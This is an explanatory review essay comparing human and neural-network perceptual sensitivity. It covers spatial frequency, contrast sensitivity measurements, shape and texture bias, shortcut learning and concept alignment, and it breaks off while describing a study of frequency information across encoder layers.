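# Human and model perceptual sensitivity: measuring the mismatch and judging what it says about learned concepts

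## Spatial frequency, visual sensitivity and what it means to share a concept

Perceptual sensitivity is the degree to which an observer's responses change when some part of a signal changes. Two observers can agree on what a photograph shows and still differ in sensitivity. For example, a person and an artificial neural network may both label a picture "cat", the person mostly because of the outline and the network mostly because of the fur. Vision scientists have measured human sensitivity in the laboratory since at least the 1960s, and machine learning researchers have run many similar experiments on networks since about 2018. Their practical reason is that a network sorting pictures by an unintended cue can pass all its designers' tests and then fail on pictures from other sources. They also have a conceptual reason, which is the harder question of whether the network's category "cat"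 is the same as the human one. If the person and the network respond to different things, it may not be, even where their labels match.

### Frequency, contrast and threshold

In a photograph of a tabby cat on a windowsill, brightness varies at several scales. Across the width of the picture, the dark body against the bright window makes one or two broad swings between light and dark, the stripes of the coat make perhaps twenty, and the single hairs make a hundred or more. Spatial frequency measures how fine this variation is by the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given width. The simplest pattern is a grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave, and any image is mathematically a sum of gratings. Blurring the photograph removes the high frequencies and keeps the low ones, so blur is a low-pass filter. As the blur increases, the hairs disappear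 first, then the stripes, leaving a cat-shaped blob.

An object's outline and surface correspond only loosely to low and high spatial frequencies, respectively. For example, an ear's crisp edge depends on high frequencies, and a zebra's broad stripes are a surface pattern with a fairly low frequency.

An octave is a doubling of frequency. The distance from 28 to 56 cycles is one octave, and the distance from 7 to 56 is three. In general, the distance from f₁ to f₂ is log₂(f₂/f₁) octaves. A band from 2 to 4 cycles is therefore as wide, in octaves, as a band from 50 to 100.

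Contrast is how much a pattern varies between light and dark. For a grating it equals (Lmax − Lmin)/(Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the highest and lowest luminance, so a uniform gray field has contrast 0 and stripes that go down to full black have contrast 1. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer detects the pattern at a set rate, such as half the time. The rate is a convention that depends on the task, and experimenters set it higher when guessing alone would give the right answer half the time. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so someone who needs a contrast of 0.01 to detect a grating has a sensitivity of 100. In people, sensitivity depends heavily on the grating's spatial frequency.

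### Cycles per image and cycles per degree

An image file has no physical size, so people who work with networks count cycles per image. For the eye, what counts is the angle that the picture covers, and vision scientists count cycles per degree of that angle. The conversion is a division:

cycles per degree = cycles per image ÷ degrees that the image spans

The angle itself is 2 × arctan(w/2d) for a picture of width w at distance d.

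Converting cycles per image to cycles per degree can change a conclusion. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that noise disturbed people's recognition of objects in photographs mainly within a one-octave band centered on 39.6 cycles per image, from 28 to 56. If the image spans 3 degrees, that band runs from about 9 to 19 cycles per degree. If the image spans 10 degrees, it runs from 2.8 to 5.6, which does not overlap with the first range.

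Viewing angles of 3 and 10 degrees are both realistic. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) used a chin rest to keep people 123 centimeters from a monitor, where pictures 256 pixels (about 6.5 centimeters) wide spanned 3 degrees. The same picture would span 10 degrees for someone leaning toward a laptop, 37 centimeters from the screen. Subramanian and colleagues tested participants online and report no viewing distance, so their band has no definite value in cycles per degree. This doesn't affect their own comparison, because they showed people and networks the same pictures and measured frequency in cycles per image. It becomes a problem when someone compares the band with a human sensitivity curve measured in cycles per degree.

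A network has no viewing distance, so the finest detail it can receive is limited by pixels. One cycle needs at least two pixels, which means an image 224 pixels wide can carry at most 112 cycles. To compare a network with human vision in cycles per degree, researchers have to assign the network a viewing distance, and a different distance would change every value on that axis. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from a human experiment in which the images spanned 3 degrees. Its range starts at one third of a cycle per degree, which is a single cycle across the image, and ends at 42.58 cycles per degree, the finest grating the monitor could show.

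### What a classifier learns from its labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of pictures, usually ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories. A convolutional network passes small filters across the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets the values for each patch depend on the others. In both, each layer turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which is the network's representation of the picture at that layer. If two pictures have nearly the same vector in the last layers, the network will give them nearly the same probabilities.

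Labels alone do not determine which part of a picture a network will use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed this by putting shape and texture in conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labeled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%, but its top label for the altered version was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner ones. They defined texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so many bottles side by side count as a texture but a single bottle does not.

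Shape bias is the score that comes out of such pictures:

shape bias = shape choices ÷ (shape choices + texture choices)

If an observer names the shape on 30 pictures out of 100, the texture on 20 and something else on 50, the shape bias is 0.6. In the original experiment, people scored 0.96 and ResNet-50 scored 0.22. Wolff and colleagues point out that, because the calculation ignores the 50 other answers, a model can score high by naming the shape on a few pictures and giving nonsense answers on the rest.

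Adversarial perturbations show a starker difference between people and networks. These are small changes to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it, and people often don't notice them. The attacker finds which way to shift each pixel to increase the network's error, shifts all the pixels that way, and repeats, keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. One common limit is 4/255, or four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

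Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, interpret adversarial failures as at least partly a case of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, and in test data of the same kind, but is not the one the designers intended. Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small, fully connected network learns the task and does well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions change, its accuracy falls to chance because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule, and more pictures with the same arrangement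 would not change that.

The same thing happens with photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", but this cue fails when a cow is on a beach. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the pneumonia rate there.

Intended generalization is behavior on new inputs that follows the feature the designers meant the model to learn. Networks with shortcuts also generalize, but they follow features the designers didn't intend. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern, unlike anything in the training set, that standard networks classify as a guitar with high certainty. The networks are applying something they learned from guitars to a new case.

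The features that designers intend a model to use also need not be the ones people use, although for everyday objects they often are. In medicine, designers may want a system that beats human judgment by using cues that people miss. Texture, a suspect cue for recognizing cats, can be a good one for other tasks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost much of their accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. This is probably because classes such as fields and residential areas differ mainly in surface pattern. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose, so a measured difference from people does not by itself show a defect.

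### Why shared concepts might have to come before shared values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people cannot hope to give AI systems human values without concept alignment, meaning that the systems and people understand the world through the same concepts. In behavioral terms, concept alignment is the degree to which a model and people sort and relate things in the same way, including in unfamiliar cases.

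The argument starts from the observation that values are about things, and that concepts determine which things. Suppose an adult and a young child want to share juice fairly. The child watches equal amounts go into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass now holds more. Even if both care equally about fairness, they will disagree about the split, because the adult has a concept of volume and the child does not. Using the same word does not guarantee having the same concept either. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit is present. The word could refer to the rabbit, to an undetached part of it or to a momentary stage of its life, and the speaker's behavior fits all of these. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had attached the word "wolf" to the snow behind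 the wolves. Instructing a system with that concept to protect wolves would do little to protect the animals.

The paper concedes that people differ over concepts such as love and democracy, and that one person thinks of a red apple where another thinks of a green one, yet they can still talk to each other. The precondition must therefore be sufficiently similar concepts rather than identical ones, and the paper proposes basing the standard on what people can reasonably expect of each other. This version of the claim is hard to reject, but it leaves open how much similarity is enough, and for which values.

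A formal version appears in Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work backward from what someone does to what that person values. Values take the form of a reward function R, which attaches a number to each action in each situation. Given a recorded path ζ, the standard method applies Bayes' rule:

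P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To compute P(ζ | R), the method assumes that the person plans more or less optimally for the reward R, and that the planning uses the true dynamics of the world, T, meaning the facts about which action leads where. People often plan with something simpler. They leave out details, or do not know them, and act on a reduced picture T̃, which the paper calls a construal. Someone who stands in a bike lane without being aware of it has a construal with no bike lane in it. An observer who assumes the true T has to conclude that the person wants a collision. The remedy is to infer the reward and the construal together:

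P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

The paper also bounds the cost of skipping this step. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on future rewards. The difference in value, on the true task, between behavior estimated with the construal and behavior estimated without it is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where |R|max is the largest reward in absolute value and the last factor is the largest mismatch between the real and the imagined consequences of any action. The first part grows quickly: γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. Still, this is a ceiling. It gives the worst case and leaves the usual case open, which is why the paper goes on to a simulation.

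Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach through a building, and she goes to the fast food restaurant because she doesn't realize the building is unlocked. The simulation represents this with three grids containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks, some of which have light blue notches that a walker can pass through. A simulated walker who prefers pink and ignores the notches reaches pink in only one of the three grids. Given these paths, the standard method gives yellow the higher reward with high confidence, while the joint method correctly gives it to pink.

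Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this hard case 70% of them identified the preference correctly, against 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. Across scenarios their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with the standard one. I would not lean on those correlations, if only

 because each rests on just four data points. The instructions had also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, which handed them the very hypothesis that the standard method lacks. The joint method had similar help, since the researchers built in the one feature that could differ between construals. They say themselves that real settings contain countless more.

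Alice knows what an unlocked door is but lacks a fact about this one. T̃ can differ from T because of a missing concept, a false belief or a lapse of attention, and the mathematical result is the same in each case. The study is therefore good evidence that an observer who ignores how a person represents a situation can infer the wrong values, but it is weaker evidence about concepts in particular.

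### Detection, reliance and concept

The notches were also hard to see, as stated in the instructions. A walker who goes around a block may be unable to tell light blue from dark blue, may see the difference but not use it, or may use color all the time but not count a light blue square as a way through. The path is the same in all three cases. Experiments on networks often have the same ambiguity, so it helps to separate three questions: what an observer can detect, what it relies on, and what it counts as an instance of a concept.

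Thresholds measure detection. An experimenter can ask a person whether the stripes are there, but has to decide where in a network to read off the answer, and the label is often a poor place. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, froze a trained AlexNet and fitted a simple linear classifier to the activity in its last convolutional layer. On pictures with conflicting cues, this classifier recovered the shape category 77.9% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. AlexNet's own shape bias was 37.5%. Information about shape was therefore available inside the network, even though its labels mostly followed texture. Because the added classifier had its own training, the result doesn't show what the network itself would do with that information.

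Reliance means that a cue drives the response. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, which was surprising because rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odor. The basic way to test reliance is to remove a cue and measure the remaining performance.

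Burgert and colleagues object to using shape bias to measure which cues people and networks rely on. When cues conflict, an observer may follow the more conspicuous one even if it isn't the one they need in ordinary pictures. The texture in the cat-and-elephant images also covers the background as well as the object. The researchers therefore suppressed one cue at a time in otherwise normal pictures. When they smoothed the texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy and people kept 98%. When they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

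The comparison between people and the network is sound, since both saw the same altered pictures. The comparison between cues is less sound because, by the paper's own measures, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. That imbalance may account for some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Despite the two titles, the finding does not refute the earlier one. Measuring which cue wins when two conflict is different from measuring how much accuracy drops when one is missing, and a network can favor texture in the first test and depend on local shape in the second.

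To find out about an observer's concept of a cat, an experimenter has to look at how the observer sorts things, especially things unlike those it learned from. Knowing what the observer can detect or relies on is not enough. A nearsighted person who takes off her glasses can't see the high frequencies but still has the same concept. The child and the adult see the two juice glasses equally well but disagree about which holds more. Geirhos and colleagues collected pairs of images that people put in the same category but networks put in different ones, and other pairs that a variety of networks group together although people see almost nothing in common between them.

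Examining the network's internal representations does not solve this problem. Researchers can compare how these representations are arranged with human judgments, for instance by checking whether the vectors for "man" and "king" stand in the same relation as those for "woman" and "queen". Rane and colleagues treat such correspondences as clues but caution that they do not guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. Quine's linguist, who observes only behavior, faces the same difficulty because any finite record of agreement fits more than one concept. The network trained on stars and moons is an example, since it agreed with the human labels on almost every picture until the stars were moved.

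## Measuring what contrast a network can detect

Vision scientists know how to answer the detection question better than the other two. For people, they measure the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), a curve that plots sensitivity against spatial frequency. Several groups have tried to measure the same curve for neural networks. They use similar stimuli but different methods for determining what the network detects, and the choice of method has a large effect on the curve.

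### The human curve

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, measured the curve on themselves. Each looked with one eye at a grating that appeared and vanished every two seconds, with no change in the screen's average brightness, and adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely visible. They did this five or ten times for each threshold. With a field of view 2 degrees wide, sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies.

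Much more data is now available than those two observers provided. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 datasets and fitted one model to all of them. The model predicts sensitivity from a pattern's spatial frequency, flicker rate, color, brightness, size and distance from the center of gaze. Its typical error is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5 in sensitivity. Achieving this fit required letting each dataset shift up or down as a whole, because absolute sensitivity varies with the experimental procedure, so the shape of the human curve is better established than its height.

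Sensitivity falls at high frequencies because the optics of the eye blur fine stripes before they reach the retina. For colored patterns, the spacing of the cones, the retina's color receptors, also sets a limit. The drop at low frequencies is usually attributed to lateral inhibition, in which neighboring cells suppress each other's responses, so a gradual change in brightness produces little net signal. This helps an observer discount shadows and uneven lighting, which mostly vary gradually, and recognize objects in different light.

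Part of the fall in sensitivity at low frequencies depends on the experiment. When Campbell and Robson widened the field from 2 to 10 degrees, so that more stripes were visible, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially. At a ten-thousandth of the original brightness, the whole curve moved toward lower sensitivity and lower frequencies. Red-green and yellow-violet patterns cause much weaker inhibition, and sensitivity to them levels off at low frequencies instead of falling. Researchers who compare a network with "the human CSF" are choosing one curve from a family. In the network studies below, one reference curve peaks at 2 to 4 cycles per degree and another at 4 to 6.

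Campbell and Robson also showed that the curve predicts the visibility of patterns other than sine waves. A hard-edged grating is the sum of a sine wave of the same frequency, with 4/π (about 1.273) times the grating's contrast, and weaker sine waves at odd multiples of that frequency (three times, five times and so on). Above about 0.8 cycles per degree, observers were 1.28 times as sensitive to hard-edged gratings as to sine-wave gratings, close to the ratio expected if only the first wave mattered. They could tell the two apart only when the wave at three times the frequency reached its own threshold. Campbell and Robson inferred that the visual system has separate mechanisms for separate frequency bands, an idea that also underlies the use of noise to find which frequencies recognition needs.

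### From answers to a threshold

Instead of letting observers adjust the contrast, experimenters often show a pattern many times at fixed contrasts, record how often the observer detects it, and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the Weibull function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here P(c) is the probability of detecting the pattern at contrast c. The scale α sets where along the contrast axis the curve rises, and the slope β sets how abruptly. Suppose that the fit gives α = 0.02 and β = 3. The observer then detects the pattern on 12% of trials at contrast 0.01, on 63% at 0.02 and on 97% at 0.03. The 50% point is where (c/α)^β equals ln 2, so

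c = 0.02 × 0.693^(1/3) = 0.0177

and the sensitivity is 1/0.0177, or about 56. If the experimenter had set the threshold at 75% detection, it would be 0.0223 and the sensitivity about 45, for the same observer and the same data.

The share of "yes" answers also depends on how willing someone is to say yes. Signal detection theory deals with this by counting false alarms, which are "yes" answers to a blank screen, as well as hits, which are "yes" answers when the pattern is there:

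d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. An observer with a d′ of 1.5 who says yes freely might have 93% hits and 50% false alarms. A cautious observer with the same d′ might have 50% hits and 7% false alarms. They see equally well, but a 50% threshold would make the first one look far more sensitive. Another solution is a forced choice, in which the experimenter shows two images and asks which one contains the pattern, so a readiness to say yes no longer helps.

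### Training a classifier to compare contrasts

A network trained to name objects has no output for "there are stripes", so the experimenter has to add a read-out, a procedure that turns the network's internal activity into an answer.

In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) used a forced choice to test 240 networks that others had trained for various tasks. They froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the extracted features. The classifier learned only to decide which of two natural images had the higher contrast. They then gave it pairs in which one image contained a grating, and measured how much contrast the classifier needed to pick the right image.

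For brightness patterns they found the human inverted U, and for the two color directions, curves that fell as frequency rose, as in people. Networks trained for low-level tasks such as removing noise matched the human curve best, but networks trained to detect edges or recognize objects also produced human-like curves. Every architecture produced such curves, some at early layers and others at middle or final layers.

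Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that deep networks model the human CSF faithfully, but Ashraf and colleagues argue that such results show only a correlation with human data and cannot accurately predict human sensitivity. The varying depth is another reason for caution, because a human-like curve somewhere in a network with many layers is weaker evidence than one at a layer chosen in advance.

### Measuring how much the network's activity changes

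Networks that output an image, such as autoencoders, can be tested without an added classifier. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, fed gratings into such networks and divided the output contrast by the input contrast. Their best network reproduced the human curves with an error of 11%, and deeper networks were less human-like. This ratio measures how strongly a network passes on each frequency, which is related to a threshold but not the same thing. Later authors have described the method as a trained classifier or as a distance between representations, so the original is worth checking before comparing its numbers with others.

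For networks that don't produce images, an experimenter can measure how much the representation changes when a grating replaces a blank field. Dekel (2017), in *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, did this with VGG-19, an older convolutional network, by averaging the absolute change over all units in a layer. Faint gratings had the largest effect at intermediate frequencies, while strong gratings had nearly the same effect at all frequencies in the late layers. Both results resemble human perception. Dekel then calculated the contrast needed at each frequency to produce a fixed change. Contrasts calculated from the last layer explained 94% of the variation in the human data, but those from the first layer explained 96%, so the layers in between contributed little to the last layer's good fit.

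The largest study of this kind is by Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...*. Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on huge datasets and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers count 45 models. Their table lists 43 trained image encoders and two reference rows, one for raw pixels and one for ColorVideoVDP, a video quality measure with a built-in model of human low-level vision. The encoders include DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

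In each trial the encoder receives a test image, for instance with a faint grating, and a reference image without it. It turns them into two vectors, F_T and F_R, and the response is the angle between these:

S = (1/π) × arccos( F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) )

S is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. If the fraction inside the brackets is 0.99, S is 0.045. The angle ignores the vectors' lengths, so doubling the activity of every unit would count as no change. Cai and colleagues tried several measures and kept the angle because its results agreed best with the human data. This choice gave the models a slight advantage, which makes poor agreement more convincing and good agreement less so.

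Because an angle does not show at what contrast a pattern becomes visible, the researchers took 20 points along the human threshold curve and multiplied the contrast at each by factors from 0.5 to 2, in ten steps. They computed the rank correlation between these factors and the angles. A model scores 1 if its angle grows with contrast and is the same at every point on the human curve. A model ten times less sensitive than people at all frequencies could also score 1, so the test compares the shapes of the human and model curves, not their heights.

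Six of the nine tests concern detection on a plain background. Four of these vary spatial frequency, using gray patches of grating, gray noise and two kinds of colored patches. Of the other two, one varies the brightness of a patch and one varies its size. The remaining three tests include two on masking and one on contrast matching, which the next part explains. Cai and colleagues reported the following scores.

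| Test | Raw pixels | All 43 encoders | DINOv2 (8 versions) | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, gray patches | 0.47 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.55 |
| Frequency, gray noise | 0.46 | 0.17–0.66 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.78 |
| Frequency, red-green | 0.52 | 0.28–0.84 | 0.41–0.53 | 0.75 |
| Frequency, yellow-violet | 0.66 | 0.27–0.81 | 0.43–0.80 | 0.93 |
| Brightness | 0.42 | 0.11–0.63 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.90 |
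| Size | 0.90 | 0.36–0.97 | 0.48–0.95 | 0.89 |
| Masking by a grating | 0.51 | 0.35–0.95 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.38–0.98 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.76 |
| Contrast matching (error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.26–0.72 | 0.26–0.38 | 0.26 |

Near threshold, none of the encoders followed the human CSF. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder showed a rough inverted U, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. The responses of OpenCLIP and SAM-2, a model that outlines objects, rose and fell irregularly. On the basic test with gray patches, 34 of the 43 encoders scored lower than the raw pixels. The score is a rough measure, since even ColorVideoVDP, which has a built-in model of human vision, reached only 0.55 on this test.

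The size test has the opposite problem. Raw pixels score 0.90, presumably because a larger patch changes more of them, so an encoder can do well without learning anything about vision. In the brightness test, all the models lost sensitivity in the dark faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suspect that the causes are the standard encoding of image files and a lack of detail in the dark parts of training photographs.

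### Masking and contrast constancy

Contrast masking means that a pattern (the target) is harder to see on top of another pattern (the mask) of similar frequency and orientation. A faint mask has little effect, although one with exactly the same stripes as the target can make the target slightly easier to see when the mask is near its own detection threshold. As the mask gets stronger, the target needs more contrast to be seen.

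Cai and colleagues tested this with a grating shown over another grating and with a grating shown over noise. DINOv2 did well in both tests, and all eight of its versions beat the raw pixels, so training had helped. Some OpenCLIP models also did well, but scores varied within the family. Of two versions with the same ViT-B/32 architecture but different training, the one from OpenAI scored 0.40 on masking by a grating, and the one trained on the public LAION-2B collection scored 0.88.

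Cai and colleagues suggest that masking is easier to match than detection because photographs are full of patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain barely visible stripes on a blank background, so training is more likely to teach a network to handle masking. They present this as a conjecture, and their method cannot test causes. Dekel had found something similar with noise on photographs. Across 1,080 images, the change in VGG-19's activity explained about 60% of the variation in the noise level that people could just detect, as did a detailed model of human perception. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 20%. Agreement between one person and another, a reasonable ceiling, was 84%.

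The remaining test is for contrast constancy. Once contrast is well above threshold, people judge it almost equally at all spatial frequencies, even though their thresholds differ greatly between frequencies. This helps an object look the same from near and far. In a 1975 experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan, people adjusted one grating until its contrast seemed to match that of another at 5 cycles per degree. Cai and colleagues adapted this for models by finding the contrast at which both gratings moved the model's representation through the same angle from that of a blank field. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the human settings, while other models were unstable or responded too weakly to low frequencies.

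They conclude that models attain such invariance through training. That is plausible for masking, but the result for raw pixels is evidence against it for constancy. Raw pixels had an error of 0.266, and only one of the 43 encoders, a version of DINOv2, did better, with 0.260. Pixels have constancy without any training, because a grating of a given contrast has the same range of pixel values whether its stripes are broad or narrow. People need to compensate for the blur of their own eyes, but the images given to networks have no such blur. A network that shows constancy may only have kept what was already in its input, and most of the encoders lost some of it.

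Overall, DINOv2 came closest to people, mainly because of its masking and matching results. In their supplement, Cai and colleagues report correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 between scores on these tests and performance on the models' usual tasks, within DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. But in the main text they write that the two appear unrelated, so the link is tentative.

### Asking a multimodal model

A multimodal language model takes images and text and answers in words, so an experimenter can ask it what an image shows. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* because they regard both trained classifiers and distances as arbitrary. They filtered random noise to one frequency band at a time and asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the image contained a pattern. They used 25 wordings of the question and 160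 contrasts between 0 and 0.8, with ten different noise images for each combination of contrast, frequency and wording. They then fitted a Weibull function to the answers, took the 50% point as the threshold, and averaged the results over the wordings.

The curves of all eight models in their comparison correlated positively with the human curve, with correlations ranging from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Correlation measures only shape, so the researchers also computed the root mean squared difference in sensitivity, which takes height into account. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest difference, 109.8, but its correlation was only 0.54. Qwen2.5-VL-3B tied for the largest difference, 131.6. No model matched the human curve in both shape and height. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

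The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some versions replaced "pattern" with words such as "design", "motif" or "noise", some added adjectives such as "discernible", and some changed the word order. The InternVL2.5 models changed their answers most, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was among the most stable. People might also deny that a patch of random noise contains a motif, even if they could see the noise clearly. An average over all the wordings therefore mixes what a model can detect with how it interprets the words.

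A yes-or-no question also brings back the problem of false alarms. The fitted function is zero at zero contrast by construction, so it cannot represent a model that answers yes to a blank image. Without a false alarm rate, high sensitivity can reflect either better detection or a greater tendency to answer yes. The contrast spacing of about 0.005 also limits the measurement. For the observer in the example above, with a sensitivity of 56, only four or five of the 160 contrasts fall on the rising part of the curve. An observer with a sensitivity above 200 would have a threshold below the first step.

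Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also checked whether the curves predict anything about recognition. In photographs from ten categories, they either removed one frequency band or added noise to it, keeping the total change in pixel values the same for every band. The two models they report, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, both lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where their contrast sensitivity peaked, and noise did more damage than removal. This is good evidence that these two models' answers about faint noise reflect something that recognition also uses. It doesn't show that the same holds for models with flat or irregular curves, because the researchers picked these two as examples of band-pass behavior.

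### How the read-out shapes the curve

Akbarinia and colleagues found human-like curves in every architecture, while Cai and colleagues found none in any encoder. They tested different networks, but the read-out could explain much of the disagreement. A trained classifier can give large weights to the few units that respond to faint stripes, whereas those units may have little effect on an angle computed over thousands of units that barely change. However, the classifier learned about contrast from natural images, in which coarse patterns carry much more energy than fine ones, so it may have picked up a frequency preference that the network does not have. For a similar reason, Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrasts introduces its own bias.

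Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, show how much sensitivity depends on the read-out. They simulated a camera with a lens and random photon noise, and measured how well different methods could detect a known pattern in its images. They compared each method with the ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the data. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, from scratch for each pattern at each contrast, with 300,000 examples. For gratings, the network's sensitivity was on average only 2.86% below the ideal, while that of a linear support vector machine, a simpler classifier, was 63% below. The network was therefore more than twice as sensitive, though both worked on images from the same camera.

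With noise of this kind, the ideal observer does not lose sensitivity at low frequencies, so a network that matches it will not show the low-frequency drop seen in the human curve. The network did not always match the ideal observer. It was 5.87% below the ideal for faces and about 18% below for regular textures. For dense, irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network, which in several cases did worse than the simpler classifier. A CSF measured with gratings would not have revealed this weakness.

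A similar method produces a human-like result when the camera is a simulated eye. *Limits on Human Contrast Sensitivity Imposed by the Initial Visual Encoding* describes a model that passes gratings through the measured optics of the eye, a mosaic of cones and the retinal cells that respond to the cones. A classifier trained on the output of these cells reproduces core features of human contrast sensitivity. The two simulations suggest that a well-trained classifier's sensitivity reflects the limits of the stages before it. Pretrained networks have no such eye stage unless an experimenter filters the input to imitate one. If a network without this filtering shows a human-like curve, the curve must come from its architecture, its training or the read-out. To find out which, an experimenter can apply the same read-out to raw pixels and to an untrained copy of the network.

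The same problem appears with networks that learned to match images with text. Cai and colleagues' angle measure gave no consistent curve for OpenCLIP. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested CLIP and the related SigLIP2 by checking whether an image lay closer to a text such as "an image with a pattern" or one such as "a flat image". This gave fairly flat curves, higher than those of the multimodal language models. The studies may have used different versions of the networks, but someone who read only one study would get a very different idea of how such networks respond to contrast than someone who read only the other.

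### Rounding and pixels per degree

Ordinary image files store brightness in 8 bits per color channel, which allows 256 levels, too few for some threshold measurements. On the display that Cai and colleagues simulated, a background of 100 candelas per square meter corresponds to about level 137, and going up one level raises the luminance by about 1.6%. A grating with a contrast below about 0.008 stays within half a level of the background, so rounding turns it into uniform gray. Without the rounding, a person with a sensitivity of 200 could see a grating with a contrast of 0.005.

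Cai and colleagues avoided this by changing the models to accept unrounded numbers. The change was necessary for a comparison with human thresholds, but it means the test includes signals that an 8-bit file cannot represent. A test of what a deployed system can detect should use the files the system will receive. A threshold near 0.008 measured with 8-bit files may be due to the file format.

Each study also has to assume a viewing distance for the network. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, a typical value for modern monitors, though they call the choice arbitrary. Their 224-pixel images therefore spanned 3.7 degrees. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree. A grating with 15 pixels per cycle has 4 cycles per degree under Cai and colleagues' assumption, but it would have 5 if the same image spanned 3 degrees, as in the human experiment from which Wolff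 and colleagues took their viewing distance. Small differences between a model's peak frequency and the human one therefore mean little. The height of a curve and its width in octaves are safer to compare, because a new viewing distance shifts the whole curve along the frequency axis without changing either.

An image at 60 pixels per degree can show at most 30 cycles per degree, because each cycle needs at least two pixels, yet Cai and colleagues list frequencies up to 32. By the usual sampling rule, a grating of 32 cycles per degree would appear as one of 28, so the last points on such a curve deserve little weight.

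### How much frequency information each layer keeps

The choice of layer is part of the read-out, and Kitessa and Zhao (2026) measured how much it matters in *Beyond Compression*. They divided the spatial frequencies of natural photographs into 12 bands and computed each band's share of each image's energy. They then trained linear models to predict these shares from the activity at four stages of two frozen CLIP encoders and one frozen version of DINOv2. They used 10,000 images from each of two collections and held back a fifth for testing. The score is the correlation between predicted and true shares.

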